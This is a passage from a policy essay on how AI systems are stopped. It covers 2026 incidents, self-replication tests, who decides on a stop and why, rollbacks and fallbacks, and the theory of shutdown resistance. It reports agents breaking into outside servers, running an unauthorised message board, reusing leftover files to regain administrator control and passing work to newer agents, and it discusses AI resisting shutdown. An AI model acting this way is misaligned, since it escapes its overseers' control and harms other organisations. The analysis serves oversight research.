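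Material left behind by one model can also help another. On 19 July, agents running a different OpenAI model found files from the earlier attack in an internal service and used them to regain administrator control. The agents that had left the files did not need to be running for this to happen. In the formula, the second attack counts as part of the harm they caused that continued afterwards.

In an earlier clean-up on 6 July, OpenAI switched to a new copy of the service that agents had been using as a message board, which erased their messages. The agents had a new board by 8 July. OpenAI notes that the model behind most of the attack had trained while agents could still use the old board, and that its training had sometimes rewarded unauthorised cooperation. Erasing the messages could not remove what the model had already learned. On 25 July the company stopped all training and inference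 for that model and others derived from it.

Programs on other people's machines can be the hardest to remove, because the developer may not know where they are. Schneier compares the July attack with the Morris worm of 1988, another experiment that escaped from its creator. The worm was a small program that copied itself between computers on the early internet. Its author could not recall it. A friend posted instructions for stopping it, but the overloaded network delayed them until they were of little use. OpenAI's agents were much easier to stop, because they ran on OpenAI's computers and needed its model to continue.

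The AI Kill Switch Act deals with only part of this problem. If the Medicare breach counted as a covered incident, the Act's 15-day reporting deadline would have required OpenAI to report it by 26 August, about two weeks before it told Australia. But it is doubtful that the breach would have counted, because it happened during an internal test, and the report would have gone to the U.S. government. An order under the Act requires a company to notify users where it can, but Services Australia, the victim, had not been using the agent. Congress could add a duty to notify anyone whose systems the agent has entered and to help them find what it left there.

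### Whether a model could copy itself

A working copy of the model would be the most serious thing to outlast a stop. A model could make one by self-replicating, which means copying its weights to another computer and starting to run there without a person's help. The copy could continue the harm after the developer had stopped every instance it knew about.

In December 2024, researchers at Fudan University in Shanghai reported that two open-weight models had copied themselves, one in 50% of trials and the other in 90%. The researchers had told the models to do it and had given them access to their own weights on a machine with few safeguards. The result shows that the models could copy files and start a program, which is much easier than getting out of a protected data centre.

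AISI's RepliBench, published in April 2025, tested more of the steps separately, with 65 tasks in 20 groups, including obtaining weights, renting computers and keeping a copy running. The best model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, had a more than 50% chance of succeeding within ten attempts in 15 of the groups. It had trouble with identity checks and with setting up a copy that would last. AISI later reported that success rates in its self-replication tests had risen from 5% in 2023 to 60% in 2025.

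These tests used simplified versions of real defences, and success at separate steps does not show that a model could complete all of them in order. If replication took five steps and each had an independent 60% chance of success, a single attempt would have about an 8% chance of succeeding, although a model might get many attempts. The tests also measured what a model can do when asked, so they do not show whether it would ever try on its own.

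The models in those tests are much less capable than those of 2026. In July, OpenAI's agents found passwords, took over servers at another company and used an outside account to store files for several days, all of which would help a model trying to copy itself. Neither company has reported that a model copied its weights, and Anthropic says explicitly that Claude did not. Money is also a practical limit. During its test, Mythos 5 tried several ways to get money for a phone number, and all of them failed. Running a copy of a large model would require at least a server that costs thousands of dollars a month, unless the model could use someone else's without being noticed.

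Agents' work can continue after a single instance is stopped, even if no weights have been copied. During the July attack, the agent that had started the main message board passed its notes to a newer agent with the same task and more time left to run, which went on to direct hundreds of others. Stopping the first agent at that point would have achieved little. Both agents depended on OpenAI's computers, so stopping all inference there would have ended the work, unless a copy of the weights had been on somebody else's server.

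If an agent might have copied itself elsewhere, even a small chance that the copy keeps running can matter more than all the harm done before the stop. Suppose an agent does $10,000 of damage an hour and the developer stops it after one hour. If there is a 1% chance that a copy keeps running for 90 days at the same rate, the expected further damage is $216,000. Stopping the original agent in half the time would save only $5,000. The developer would do better to limit how quickly data can leave the machines that store the agent's weights. A tight enough limit could stretch the transfer from hours to days, which would give staff a chance to notice it before it finished.

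## Who would order a stop, and what deters them

Noticing a problem early helps only if somebody then orders a stop. On 27 June 2026 OpenAI's on-call staff had a correct alert about the agents that later broke into Hugging Face, and they let the test continue. Whoever orders a stop usually loses work or revenue immediately if it was a mistake, while most of the benefit of a correct stop goes to strangers.

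### Six people who could give the order

| Who | What they probably know | What a mistaken stop could cost them | What they gain from a correct one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Engineer on duty | The alert and the logs | Blame from managers, perhaps the job | Little, since nobody sees the harm that didn't happen |
| Chief executive | Staff summaries, the finances and rivals' plans | Revenue, a launch date, investors' confidence | Fewer lawsuits and scandals |
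| Board | What the executives report, often days later | A quarrel with the executives | A company that keeps its long-term value |
| Cloud host | Abuse on its own platform | Sales, a contract dispute with the developer | Safety for its other customers |
| Customer | What the model did in its own business | Hours of work | An end to its own losses |
| Official | Intelligence, and reports from several companies | Lawsuits and accusations of favouritism | Public safety, credit for it, and influence over the company |

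The engineer is often best placed to see what the model is doing but has the least incentive to stop it. Her manager will see how much money a needless stop cost by the next morning, but nobody can prove how much harm a justified stop prevented. It is therefore safer for her career to ask somebody senior first, which can delay the stop by hours.

A customer has better incentives, at least when the harm falls on itself. The freight firm loses money for as long as its agent cancels bookings, and it also bears the cost of switching the agent off. But if the agent were sending fraudulent invoices to other companies, the firm might not notice or might have little reason to stop it quickly.

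Boards matter most when an executive refuses to act. Anthropic published a prospectus for its planned share listing on 26 October. Sharma (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing raises a costly question*, notes that the prospectus identifies who can pause a release, and urges investors to test whether that authority would hold if the company missed a revenue target. The Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic says its goal is to help humanity* (2026) reports that ordinary shareholders will have no say in how the company is run. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concludes that the founders will largely control it through a special class of share. With the employees' votes, they can also overrule the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which is meant to hold the company to its public purpose. This arrangement could protect a chief executive from angry shareholders if the executive wanted to withdraw a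 profitable model. It also leaves hardly anyone able to overrule founders who want to keep the model running.

Amazon's behaviour in June shows that a host with money at stake may still raise an alarm. Amazon invests in Anthropic, rents it computers and resells its models. Yet its chief executive, Andy Jassy, took his researchers' findings about Fable 5 to senior officials on 11 June, according to media reports collected by Nolan (2026) in *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down*. Amazon left the decision on whether to stop the model to others. It is unclear whether the government had asked Amazon to test it.

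### The price of one day

Reuters reported in August, citing one source, that Anthropic's annualised revenue had passed $65 billion by the end of July 2026, or about $178 million a day. Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s financials are surprisingly strong* (2026) puts third-quarter revenue at $16.8 billion, based on media reports, or about $183 million a day.

Suppose a company of this size must decide whether to switch off all its models for a day because of a danger that may not be real. A stop is worthwhile for whoever decides if

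p × H × s > C

where p is the probability that stopping prevents the harm, H is the size of the harm, s is the share of it that the decision-maker would bear, and C is the cost of the stop. Let H be $10 billion and C be $178 million. Society bears all of the harm, so s is 1 and the stop pays for itself if p is above 1.8%. If the company would bear only a tenth of the harm, through lawsuits and lost business, the stop pays for the company only above 17.8%.

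Between those two figures, a company that follows its own financial interest keeps its models running when society would be better off if it stopped them for a day. At a probability of 5%, for instance, stopping prevents an expected $500 million of harm but saves the company only $50 million. Nobody would know the probability this precisely. If the staff's estimates ranged from 1% to 20%, an executive who wanted to keep the models running could easily find a reason to prefer the low ones.

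Lost revenue overstates the cost where customers switch to another model. When Anthropic withdrew Fable 5, its customers could still use Opus 4.8, so the company kept some of their business. If 80% of the spending moved to its other models, the lost revenue would fall to $36 million a day and the company's threshold to 3.6%. Customers who go to a rival do cost the company money, but society loses much less, because the rival earns the revenue and the customers still get most of the help they wanted. (Society's loss could also exceed the revenue if customers have no good substitute, since they usually get more from a model than they pay for it.)

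Executives may worry more about losing customers for good. Losing 1% of its business for a year would cost the company another $650 million and raise its threshold from 17.8% to about 83%. Stopping would save little in the meantime. Anthropic has committed at least $417 billion since late 2025 to renting chips and servers, and it owes that money regardless of its sales, according to Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic IPO faces commoditization risks*.

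Concern about its share price could deter a company from ordering a stop or encourage it to order one. At a valuation of $1.5 trillion, a 1% fall wipes out $15 billion, as much as 84 days of revenue. A sudden shutdown might cause a fall that large, but a disaster that the company had known about and allowed to continue would probably cause a larger one.

### When companies gave in to pressure

Officials spent hours on 12 June trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw Fable 5 voluntarily, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026). A source at the company told Axios that the government called at 1 pm and gave it 90 minutes to take down both models, without explaining the threat. The formal order came more than four hours after that call, so the argument about whether to stop took nearly as long as the shutdown that evening.

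Amodei told the officials they had misunderstood the problem, according to Politico's account of the calls, relayed in Hindustan Times' *90-min ultimatum, tense calls, wellness retreat*. He thought Amazon had found a narrow gap in the safeguards. Rozenshtein quotes David Sacks, the White House adviser, accusing Anthropic of having "prioritized the continued offering of the consumer model over safety".

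Anthropic had a financial reason to refuse. Yeni Şafak reports that more than 80% of Anthropic's revenue in the latest quarter came from models less than six months old, so the company depends heavily on new releases. But a company that believes an alarm is false will also refuse, and nothing public shows which motive mattered more. The refusal is therefore only moderate evidence that revenue deterred a stop. It is much stronger evidence that a developer and a government can disagree about whether the same finding justifies a stop.

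Competition had already led Anthropic to give up a promise to stop. Its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out its rules for managing dangerous capabilities, had included a pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards, but the version that took effect on 24 February 2026 dropped that pledge. Semafor reported that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. The argument for the change is that a careful developer that stops alone may let less careful ones get ahead. That may well be true, but none of the leading companies keeps its lead for long, so Anthropic might seldom meet its condition for pausing. Mowshowitz reads the prospectus as confirming that the company will not slow down alone.

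Customers can also pressure a company into reversing a withdrawal. In August 2025 OpenAI launched GPT-5 and removed an older model, GPT-4o, from ChatGPT. Many users had grown attached to GPT-4o and objected, and within days OpenAI restored it for paying subscribers. OpenAI had removed it to simplify its product, not because of a danger, so it had little reason to resist. Still, executives who withdraw a popular model for safety reasons can expect the same complaints, perhaps from the users they are trying to protect.

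### The protest against the June suspension

Security experts objected to the suspension of Fable 5 and Mythos 5 almost at once. Alex Stamos, a former head of security at Facebook, organised an open letter that had over 40 signatures by Sunday 14 June (Axios, *Cyber leaders defend Anthropic's banned model*, 2026) and nearly 150 by Tuesday (Axios, *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders*, 2026). The signatories argued that the suspension hurt defenders more than attackers, because other leading models had the same weakness. They also wrote that it had "created market uncertainty" without any real risk to justify it (quoted in IAPP, *The global implications of the White House's export controls on Anthropic*).

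If they were right, the calculation above leaves out an important drawback of a stop. Stopping a model that finds software flaws delays their repair, which could help the attackers the stop is meant to hinder. Krikorian, Mozilla's chief technology officer, gives some evidence in *Mythos and Fable can make us all safer*. Mozilla's Firefox team fixed 271 bugs in one release with the help of the earlier Mythos Preview model. By late May, Anthropic had reported 1,596 flaws found across 281 open-source projects.

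But programmers had repaired only 97 of those 1,596 flaws, or about 6%. Krikorian himself says there is a shortage of people to sort and repair them. Defenders already had a long list to work through, so a suspension of under three weeks may have delayed fewer repairs than the protest suggests.

Lasting commercial damage is also hard to find. Anthropic's revenue rose from $11.6 billion in the second quarter to $16.8 billion in the third, despite the suspension. But growth slowed, and Understanding AI calls the reason an open question, so some customers may have left because of the suspension. Anthropic told investors that similar government action could happen again and do "significant reputational harm", according to Mint's *Anthropic warns government views of its AI could affect business*.

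### Stops that companies chose

OpenAI gave up a major release without a government order. On 28 September 2026 The Wall Street Journal reported that the company had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release to the public in October. In internal tests the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope. Shelving it meant losing sales and giving rivals time, so commercial pressure doesn't always stop a company from withholding a model.

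Anthropic also accepted a delay, postponing the main training of a new model for more than a month while it improved protection against theft of the weights, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic IPO filing reveals month-long AI training pause and security failures* (2026). Anthropic told investors that such pauses could delay revenue and leave it behind competitors. Both companies also halted reinforcement learning or testing during the summer, at their own expense.

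In all of these cases the company stopped something that the public did not yet have, so no customer lost a service, and OpenAI still had GPT-6 Astra to sell. OpenAI had also spent two months under scrutiny for the Hugging Face breach, which must have made another incident look especially damaging. By contrast, Fable 5 and GPT-4o were already in use when Anthropic refused to withdraw one and OpenAI restored the other. These cases are too few to establish a rule, but they fit the companies' incentives, because cancelling a release costs less and annoys fewer people than taking a product away. A legal power to order a stop may therefore matter most after release.

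### Why an official might stop too much or too little

Government officials do not lose revenue when they stop a model, so they can order a stop where a company would hesitate. For the same reason, they can order one that does more harm than good.

Officials may have political reasons to order a stop. In June the Trump administration was already fighting Anthropic in court over military use of its models. Rozenshtein notes that Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth celebrated the export order, and that the government reportedly had no plans to restrict other models with comparable hacking abilities. An administration official gave Axios a different explanation, that no other model on the market was as capable as Mythos. Nolan reports that Sacks denied any link to the military dispute. Krikorian points out that the government published no threshold, technical finding or means of appeal, so outsiders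 could not tell a security decision from a political one.

Officials who have the power to stop models can also influence companies without using it. Bove notes that the risk of another shutdown could threaten Anthropic's share listing, which gave the company a reason to please the administration. When Fable 5 returned, Anthropic promised to let federal authorities test its new models before release. That seems sensible, but an administration could use the same pressure to win concessions unrelated to safety.

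But fear of a false alarm discourages officials from ordering a stop. Both the American and British governments had reviewed Fable 5 before its release, according to CEPA, a foreign-policy think tank. An official who stops a model after such a review has to explain what the review missed. If the danger turns out to be minor, critics will ask, as R Street Institute's *The Fable Fiasco* did in June, whether the government means to use a kill switch every time someone finds a vulnerability. The prospect of criticism did not deter officials in June, when they acted about a day after Jassy's warning, but it might make them slower next time. Developers may also become less open with officials who could use a disclosure against them, as Ben Murphy of the Institute for Progress warned after the order.

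Rivalry with China makes any long stop look dangerous to American officials, who do not want to hold back their own companies while Chinese ones continue. But the rivalry can also be a reason to order a stop. Semafor reported that the government suspected a Chinese-linked group of already using the method that Amazon found, though Semafor could not establish what evidence the suspicion was based on. Anthropic said that the White House had never raised this with the company.

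American officials also bear little of the harm a stop causes abroad, because foreign voters cannot punish an American president for a needless one. British hospitals and researchers had been using Fable 5, according to the member of parliament Al Carns, and politicians in France and Britain complained about depending on technology that Washington could switch off.

Voters at home may reward a government that orders a stop. After the summer's incidents, half of American adults told pollsters that AI development should pause, according to Klaassen and Frazier. But this general support may not last once people lose a service they use every day.

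### Changing the incentives

#### Triggers agreed in advance

A company could decide before a crisis what would make it stop. Bove reports that when Fable 5 returned, Anthropic said it would work with Amazon, Microsoft and Google on a common scale for the severity of jailbreaks (methods of getting past a model's safeguards) and a shared plan for responding to them. If the companies agreed in January to withdraw any model with a jailbreak that scored 8 out of 10, no executive would have to decide in June whether such a jailbreak was serious enough to justify withdrawing the model.

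They would still argue about the score, and the developer would have a strong reason to prefer a 7. An independent tester could settle the dispute. The mandatory tests that Amodei wants would already involve one, according to Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington’s Missing AI Safety Playbook*. The tester would have to finish within hours, or the developer would have to restrict the model until the result arrived.

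The February policy change shows that a company can remove its own trigger when stopping becomes expensive. A law or contract could require six months' notice before any such change takes effect. Triggers also cover only what somebody thought of beforehand, and few people would have written one for agents that set up their own message board.

#### Authority for the staff on duty

Duty staff would stop systems sooner if they needed no permission and did not fear punishment for an honest mistake. A board might let the engineer on duty stop any one model for an hour, and require an executive either to extend the stop or to record a reason for lifting it. A company with annual revenue of $65 billion takes in about $7.4 million an hour, and stopping one model for an hour would usually cost much less than that.

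Protection from blame would have helped OpenAI on 20 September, when staff were unsure whether a training run was supposed to stop, because it would have removed a reason to hesitate. It probably would not have helped on 27 June, because the staff who read that alert believed the test could safely continue, and protection from blame does not improve anyone's judgement.

#### Liability and insurance

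Making companies pay for more of the harm they cause brings their threshold for ordering a stop closer to society's. The figures below are for the same one-day stop and $10 billion harm.

| Share of the harm the company bears | Probability at which stopping pays for the company |
|---|---|
| 10% | 17.8% |
| 25% | 7.1% |
| 50% | 3.6% |
| 100% | 1.8% |

Liability works only if victims can prove what caused the harm and the company can pay. Anthropic, whose cash Mowshowitz puts at $131 billion, could pay for a $10 billion disaster, but a small developer could not, and no company could pay for a harm in the trillions. Heavy liability might make staff reluctant to write down their suspicions, because a victim's lawyers could later use the record to show that the company knew of the danger. Courts or legislators could reduce the penalty for a developer that promptly shut down its AI and told the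 people affected.

Insurance could partly undo the effect. If a company is liable for $5 billion and its insurer pays $4 billion of that, the company again bears a tenth of the harm, and its threshold returns to 17.8%. An insurer would therefore have good reason to inspect the switch, require drills, and make the company pay a large part of each loss itself. Insuring revenue lost in a good-faith stop might do more good. If the insurer paid half of the $178 million, the threshold for a company that bears a tenth of the harm would fall to 8.9%.

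The largest risks may be uninsurable. *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic warned investors the whole insurance industry might lack the capacity to cover a catastrophic AI incident. For those risks, neither liability nor insurance would give a company enough reason to stop, which is the best argument for letting the government order a stop.

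#### Limits on officials

Krikorian would require a stated threshold, written reasons, a way to contest a stop and independent checks on whether it was justified. In June, Amodei proposed a government power to block dangerous models that also included protection against political favouritism. These safeguards need not delay an urgent stop. An official could order it at once and publish the reasons within two days, leaving out any details that would help an attacker. An independent panel could meanwhile check whether comparable models had been treated the same way.

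## Stopping part of a system: restrictions, rollbacks and fallbacks

Even a justified stop order can hurt people if it interrupts an agent doing critical work. The agent may leave a transaction half finished, and the record of what it was about to do may be lost. The staff who take over may have forgotten the manual procedure or never learned it. An operator can avoid much of this harm by stopping the agent in an orderly way, or by stopping only the part that is causing the problem.

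### An interrupted hospital order

Suppose a hospital uses an AI agent to turn doctors' instructions into orders for medicines and tests. A doctor tells it to move a patient from one blood thinner to another. The agent has to cancel the old drug, check a recent kidney test, order the new drug at the right dose and notify the nurse. If somebody cuts off the model just after the agent cancels the old drug, the patient has no blood thinner on order and could develop a clot. If the agent had ordered the new drug first, cutting off the model before it canceled the old one could have left the patient taking both, with a risk of bleeding.

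A bank's database guards against this by treating a transfer between two accounts as a single transaction, which either goes through completely or changes nothing. The hospital's agent works across separate systems for orders, test results and messages, so no single transaction covers its four steps. Unless the agent's program saved the plan, the pharmacist sees only a cancelled drug, which looks like a doctor's decision to end the treatment.

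In an orderly stop, the hospital first sends new instructions to a pharmacist instead of the agent. The ordering system then freezes the agent's unfinished orders and lists them beside the doctors' original instructions. Finally, the hospital revokes the agent's password and ends its program. Checking 60 open orders at five minutes each would take one pharmacist five hours, so the list should start with the most dangerous drugs.

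Letting the agent finish its open orders would be simpler, and is fine if the hospital is stopping it for maintenance. But if the hospital suspects the agent of ordering wrong doses, letting it finish could lead to more of them. Ordinary software outside the agent should therefore freeze and list the open orders.

The hospital reaches a safe state when the agent can no longer place orders, new instructions go to a person, a person has checked every order the agent left open, and ward staff know that the agent is off. Stopping the agent immediately achieves only the first of these.

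The people who take over also need a procedure that works. Tully, Rao and colleagues (2025) note in *Patient Care Technology Disruptions Associated With the CrowdStrike Outage* that hospitals are often underprepared for losing critical systems, and that working without them makes medical errors more likely. Stopping a system may even disable the backup. *Are you ready for a cyberattack?* describes an attack in October 2020 during which one hospital network's computer staff immediately shut down all network access. That secured the main site but cut off patient records, scans, email and phones, so a backup plan that relied on phoning the pharmacy would have failed.

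Staff may have to work by hand for a long time. *Resilience in the Face of Disruption* reports that when an attack forces a hospital to use its backup procedures, it uses them for more than 24 days on average. A hospital could keep its staff in practice by running one shift a month without the agent.

### The CrowdStrike update of July 2024

Thousands of organisations can lose the same software at once. The security company CrowdStrike released a faulty update to Falcon, its program that watches for attacks on customers' computers, at 04:09 UTC on 19 July 2024 and withdrew it 78 minutes later, according to its *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024). Microsoft put the number of affected Windows computers at about 8.5 million, fewer than 1% of the total, according to TechTarget (2024).

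Withdrawing the update prevented new crashes but did not repair computers that had already installed it. Tully and colleagues explain that somebody needed direct access to each affected machine. CrowdStrike's *Remediation and Guidance Hub* (2024) says that more than 97% of Windows machines running Falcon were back online by the evening of 24 July, nearly six days after the withdrawal. Reaching that level took more than 100 times as long as withdrawing the update. CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) puts the figure at about 99% on 29 July, a shortfall within normal weekly variation.

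Delta Air Lines cancelled about 7,000 flights over five days. In a securities filing reproduced by Board Cybersecurity (2024), the airline estimated its direct revenue loss at $380 million. Fortune (2024) reports another $170 million in costs for passengers' expenses and crews.

Tully and colleagues detected disruption at 759 of the 2,232 American hospitals they had data on. Of 1,098 services that failed, 239 directly supported patient care, including systems for viewing scans and monitoring unborn babies. About 58% of the outages they timed ended within six hours, but 7.8% lasted more than two days. They measured the outages over the internet, so they could not tell how many patients were harmed.

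A hosted AI model should be easier to bring back, because the developer can restore it centrally. Anthropic restored Fable 5 in July 2026 without repairing any customer's computer. But losing an agent could be worse in another way, because somebody else has to do its work until it returns. Falcon only protected the computers that people worked on, so people could resume their work once the computers restarted.

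CrowdStrike now releases such updates to a small group of computers first and lets customers choose when to install them. A developer could return a model to service in the same way, starting with a few customers who have agreed to watch for problems.

### Slowing, suspending and blocking

The idea of preparing a range of partial measures for AI comes from *Deployment Corrections* (2023), by Joe O'Brien, Shaun Ee and Zoe Williams of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy. They adapted the idea from cybersecurity and took many of the measures from earlier work by Shevlane and colleagues. *Adapting cybersecurity frameworks to manage frontier AI risks* (2024) adds that developers can combine the measures but need agreed thresholds and continuous monitoring to use them. Anadolu Agency notes that the AI Kill Switch Act lists several of these measures, including switching to a backup system or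 an earlier version.

The mildest measure is to slow the service by capping how many requests each user can make. A developer can do this in minutes at the gateway. It works against harm that depends on volume. A fraudster who had been sending 10,000 emails an hour would need more than four days to send the same number under a cap of 100 an hour. A cap does little about harm that takes only a few answers, such as help with a pathogen. It also delays legitimate work. *Deployment Corrections* describes a developer limiting this problem by exempting approved customers in emergency services and energy.

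Suspending accounts is just as quick and doesn't affect other customers. But offenders may break into accounts that the developer trusts. In one of the paper's scenarios, a company disconnects even its approved customers for this reason. Suspension can also harm innocent people. If one hospital employee misuses a shared account, suspending it might cut off the whole hospital.

Taking away a tool or permission stops an agent from acting but lets it keep answering. The hospital could let its agent draft orders while requiring a pharmacist to submit them. This change also takes minutes, and the hospital doesn't need the developer's help because it controls the ordering system. But the agent may have another way to get the same result, such as messaging a nurse to ask her to enter the order. Checking drafts takes staff time, and pharmacists who approve hundreds of correct ones may stop reading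 them carefully.

Blocking a category of request is quick only if the developer already has a classifier that can identify it. Anthropic took less than three weeks to train and test the classifier it added to Fable 5 in June. When that classifier blocks a request, the user gets a notice and the request goes to the older Opus 4.8, which inconveniences the user less than a flat refusal. Some harmful requests will still get through in unfamiliar wording. A developer can catch more of them if it accepts blocking more harmless requests too, and Anthropic says it deliberately did this with Fable 5.

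### Restricting access to vetted users

Restricting a model to vetted users makes sense when the danger depends on who is using it. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards than Fable 5 but returned first, in June. Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026) quotes Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick's letter, which allowed access for "certain trusted partners" listed in an annex. The letter also allowed access for those organisations' foreign employees, whom the original order had excluded. *US allows partial release of Anthropic's Mythos AI model* (Fatimah, 2026) quotes Anthropic describing the recipients as organisations that "operate and defend critical infrastructure".

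Restricting access to vetted users is fast if the list of them already exists. In June, the company and the government needed two weeks of daily talks to agree on the partial return. Vetting can also go wrong, since an approved organisation may employ a thief or lose a password. Semafor reports that American officials worried Mythos had gone to partners too closely linked to China. Legitimate users who are not on the list lose access. On 30 June, Anthropic was still working with the government to restore access for its international partners.

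### Returning to an earlier version

OpenAI finished releasing an update to its GPT-4o model on Friday 25 April 2025. The new version was noticeably more sycophantic, meaning that it tried too hard to please. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) says that the problem was clear by Sunday. Late that night, staff reduced much of the effect by changing the system prompt, the standing instructions that the model receives with each conversation.

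On Monday the company began a full rollback, replacing the model with its previous version. This took about 24 hours because staff wanted to keep the service stable and avoid new faults. Free users got the old version before paying users (The Decoder, 2025).

Changing the prompt was faster than the rollback because it left the same model running, but the tendency remained in the weights. The rollback removed the updated weights from service. Noticing the problem took longer than either step. Before the release, some of OpenAI's expert testers had said that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but the company released it anyway because users in a small trial liked it.

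A rollback cannot undo what the faulty version has already done, such as persuading someone to make an impulsive decision. It also removes any improvements that came with the update. The developer also needs a working copy of the old version and enough chips to run both versions during the change.

### Moving to another model

A customer can also switch to a different model, perhaps from another company. This avoids any fault specific to the first model and can take seconds if the customer has already tested the replacement. Otherwise it may take weeks, because instructions that work well with one model can fail with another. Gary Barlet of Illumio told ITPro that organisations should seek alternatives and avoid unnecessary dependence on one provider. But if thousands of customers have chosen the same alternative, it may not have enough capacity.

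People misusing the first model can switch too, and even legitimate users may move somewhere with less oversight. Camille Stewart Gloster, a former White House cyber official, warned in Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic’s AI Model Suspension Vexes Its Cyber, Tech Customers* (2026) that a blunt restriction could "push workarounds into less transparent channels".

*Deployment Corrections* also suggests falling back on ordinary software or human operators for safety-critical customers, and writing these plans into contracts. It recommends exceptions to guarantees of continuous service, so that a developer doesn't restore a dangerous model to avoid paying for the outage. The paper notes that for some tasks, such as deciding whether to launch a nuclear weapon, relying on a fallback may be riskier than limiting the role of AI from the start.

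### Where partial measures fail

A partial measure works only if the operator has diagnosed the problem correctly. When Knight Capital tried to roll back its software in 2012, it spread the fault instead of fixing it. A developer could make a similar mistake with a jailbreak. Anthropic distinguishes narrow jailbreaks, which unlock a specific behaviour, from universal ones, which unlock a wide range. Blocking one category of request may be enough for a narrow jailbreak, but it would leave most of the danger from a universal one. Anthropic's proposed severity scale accounts for this breadth, which could help a developer choose the right measure.

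The earlier version or replacement model may share the fault. OpenAI had discussed the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o before the April update, so the older version may have had a milder form of it. In Anthropic's tests, Opus 4.8, which now receives Fable 5's blocked requests, was among the models that reproduced the most serious result in Amazon's report. If the government was right that this result was dangerous, sending such a request to Opus 4.8 does not remove the danger.

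Trying mild measures first can also delay a necessary full stop. In another scenario from *Deployment Corrections*, one instance of a model secretly takes over other users' requests to get more computing power. By 2 am, about 15% of the model's responses are unrelated to what users asked. An automatic limit cuts off most customers once users mark 3% of responses as unsatisfactory. But people see only a tenth of the faulty responses, because software handles the rest. Even if they marked every faulty response they saw, the limit would not take effect until around 3 am, when about 30% of responses would be faulty.

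Essential customers stay connected, and their requests continue to go wrong. These failures help the staff work out the cause, but they don't find it until 5 am, when they shut the model down. The partial stop has let the model run for about two more hours. The developer also refuses to bring back any earlier model until it has checked that model for the same behaviour.

The developer could instead stop everything first and then restore the service in stages, as happened with Mythos 5. This is safer if the damage could be irreversible and nobody knows the cause, provided that customers can manage without the model. Stopping everything is also easier soon after a release, before much other software depends on the model. Microsoft withdrew its Tay chatbot after 16 hours, and Meta withdrew its Galactica model after three days.

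### Choosing a measure for one incident

Suppose 40 hospitals use the same ordering agent. It places 12,000 orders a day, 600 of them for children. The developer updated the model on Monday, and by Wednesday pharmacists at two hospitals have found adult doses on children's orders. Judging by the records, about 1% of children's orders since Monday appear to be dangerously wrong. The developer estimates a 20% chance that the fault also affects 0.1% of adults' orders. It also estimates a 20% chance that the earlier version has all the same faults.

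The table uses invented figures. Entering an order by hand takes six minutes, and the staff, who are out of practice, make a dangerous mistake in one in every 2,000 orders. Checking one of the agent's drafts takes a minute and catches 90% of its mistakes. The table counts the staff's mistakes as well as the agent's.

| Measure | Extra staff time per day, all hospitals | Expected dangerous orders per day |
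|---|---|---|
| No action | None | 8.3 |
| Suspend the two hospitals that reported the fault | 60 hours | 8.2 |
| Halve the number of orders the agent can place | 600 hours | 7.1 |
| Stop the agent completely | 1,200 hours | 6.0 |
| Enter children's orders by hand | 60 hours | 2.6 |
| Return to the earlier version | None after the change | 1.7 |
| Check every draft | 200 hours | 0.8 |
| Enter children's orders by hand and check all other drafts | 250 hours | 0.5 |

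The hospitals should start with the last option, which takes each of them a little over six hours of staff time a day. They can do it at once through their own ordering systems. Meanwhile, the developer can run this week's children's orders through the earlier version without sending the results to any pharmacy. If the doses are right, the hospitals can move to that version a few at a time and keep checking drafts for the first few days. Restricting access to vetted users would not help, because nobody is misusing the agent. A different model would need more testing than the earlier version.

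Stopping the agent completely does badly here because the staff are out of practice. If they made a dangerous mistake in only one of every 100,000 orders, a full stop would be the safest choice, with about 0.1 dangerous orders a day compared with 0.2 for the combined measure. However, it would still take 1,200 hours.

The table also assumes that the agent makes mistakes but stays within its permissions. If the hospitals found in the logs that it had submitted an order after they revoked its permission to do so, they should stop it completely, because nobody could then estimate what it would do next.

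## Systems that might resist being shut down

Even a complete stop of the hospitals' ordering agent depends on the agent not interfering. Most software, such as a spreadsheet, cannot notice that someone is about to close it, but an agent that reads email, writes programs and plans several steps ahead might. Researchers have argued for more than a decade about whether such an agent would then have a reason to prevent the shutdown.

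### Why almost any goal could be a reason to stay on

Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, give the shortest version of the argument, which comes from their co-author Stuart Russell: "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead". A robot built only to fetch coffee has no fear of death. But switching it off would leave the coffee unfetched, so a plan that prevents the shutdown scores higher than one that allows it. The same reasoning applies to a robot built to cure a disease or to win at chess. (In this literature, words such as "prefer" describe which option a program selects and do not imply feelings.)

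*Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad 2026) examines one attempt to state this mathematically, a theorem by Victoria Krakovna and Janos Kramar. Training rewards a system only in the situations it meets, so many different goals could fit the same training record. Suppose the system then meets a new situation in which it can either shut down or continue with something else. For every goal that makes shutting down the best choice, another goal fits the training record equally well but swaps the values of the two options, so that continuing is best. If the two goals are equally likely, the chance of shutdown is at most a half. With nine such alternatives to shutdown, that limit falls to about one in ten.

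Thorstad objects that the two goals are not equally likely. A person who has learned not to steal garden snakes will not steal an albino snake just because they have never seen one before, and current models also apply what they have learned to new cases. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) similarly objects to another theorem of this kind, arguing that facts about most possible goals reveal little about how a particular agent will behave. Thorstad adds that an agent may have several goals, which could include respect for people's wishes.

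These are good objections to the claim that resistance is inevitable. But the coffee argument still holds as a description of an incentive to resist, which designers have to remove or outweigh.

### Why paying a system to accept shutdown creates new problems

*Corrigibility* (Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2015) was the first well-known attempt to remove the incentive to resist shutdown. It defines a corrigible system as one that tolerates or helps its programmers' attempts to alter it or turn it off, and does not manipulate or deceive them. Such a system also tends to repair safety measures that break, or at least to report the fault, and it preserves the programmers' ability to correct it and any new systems it builds.

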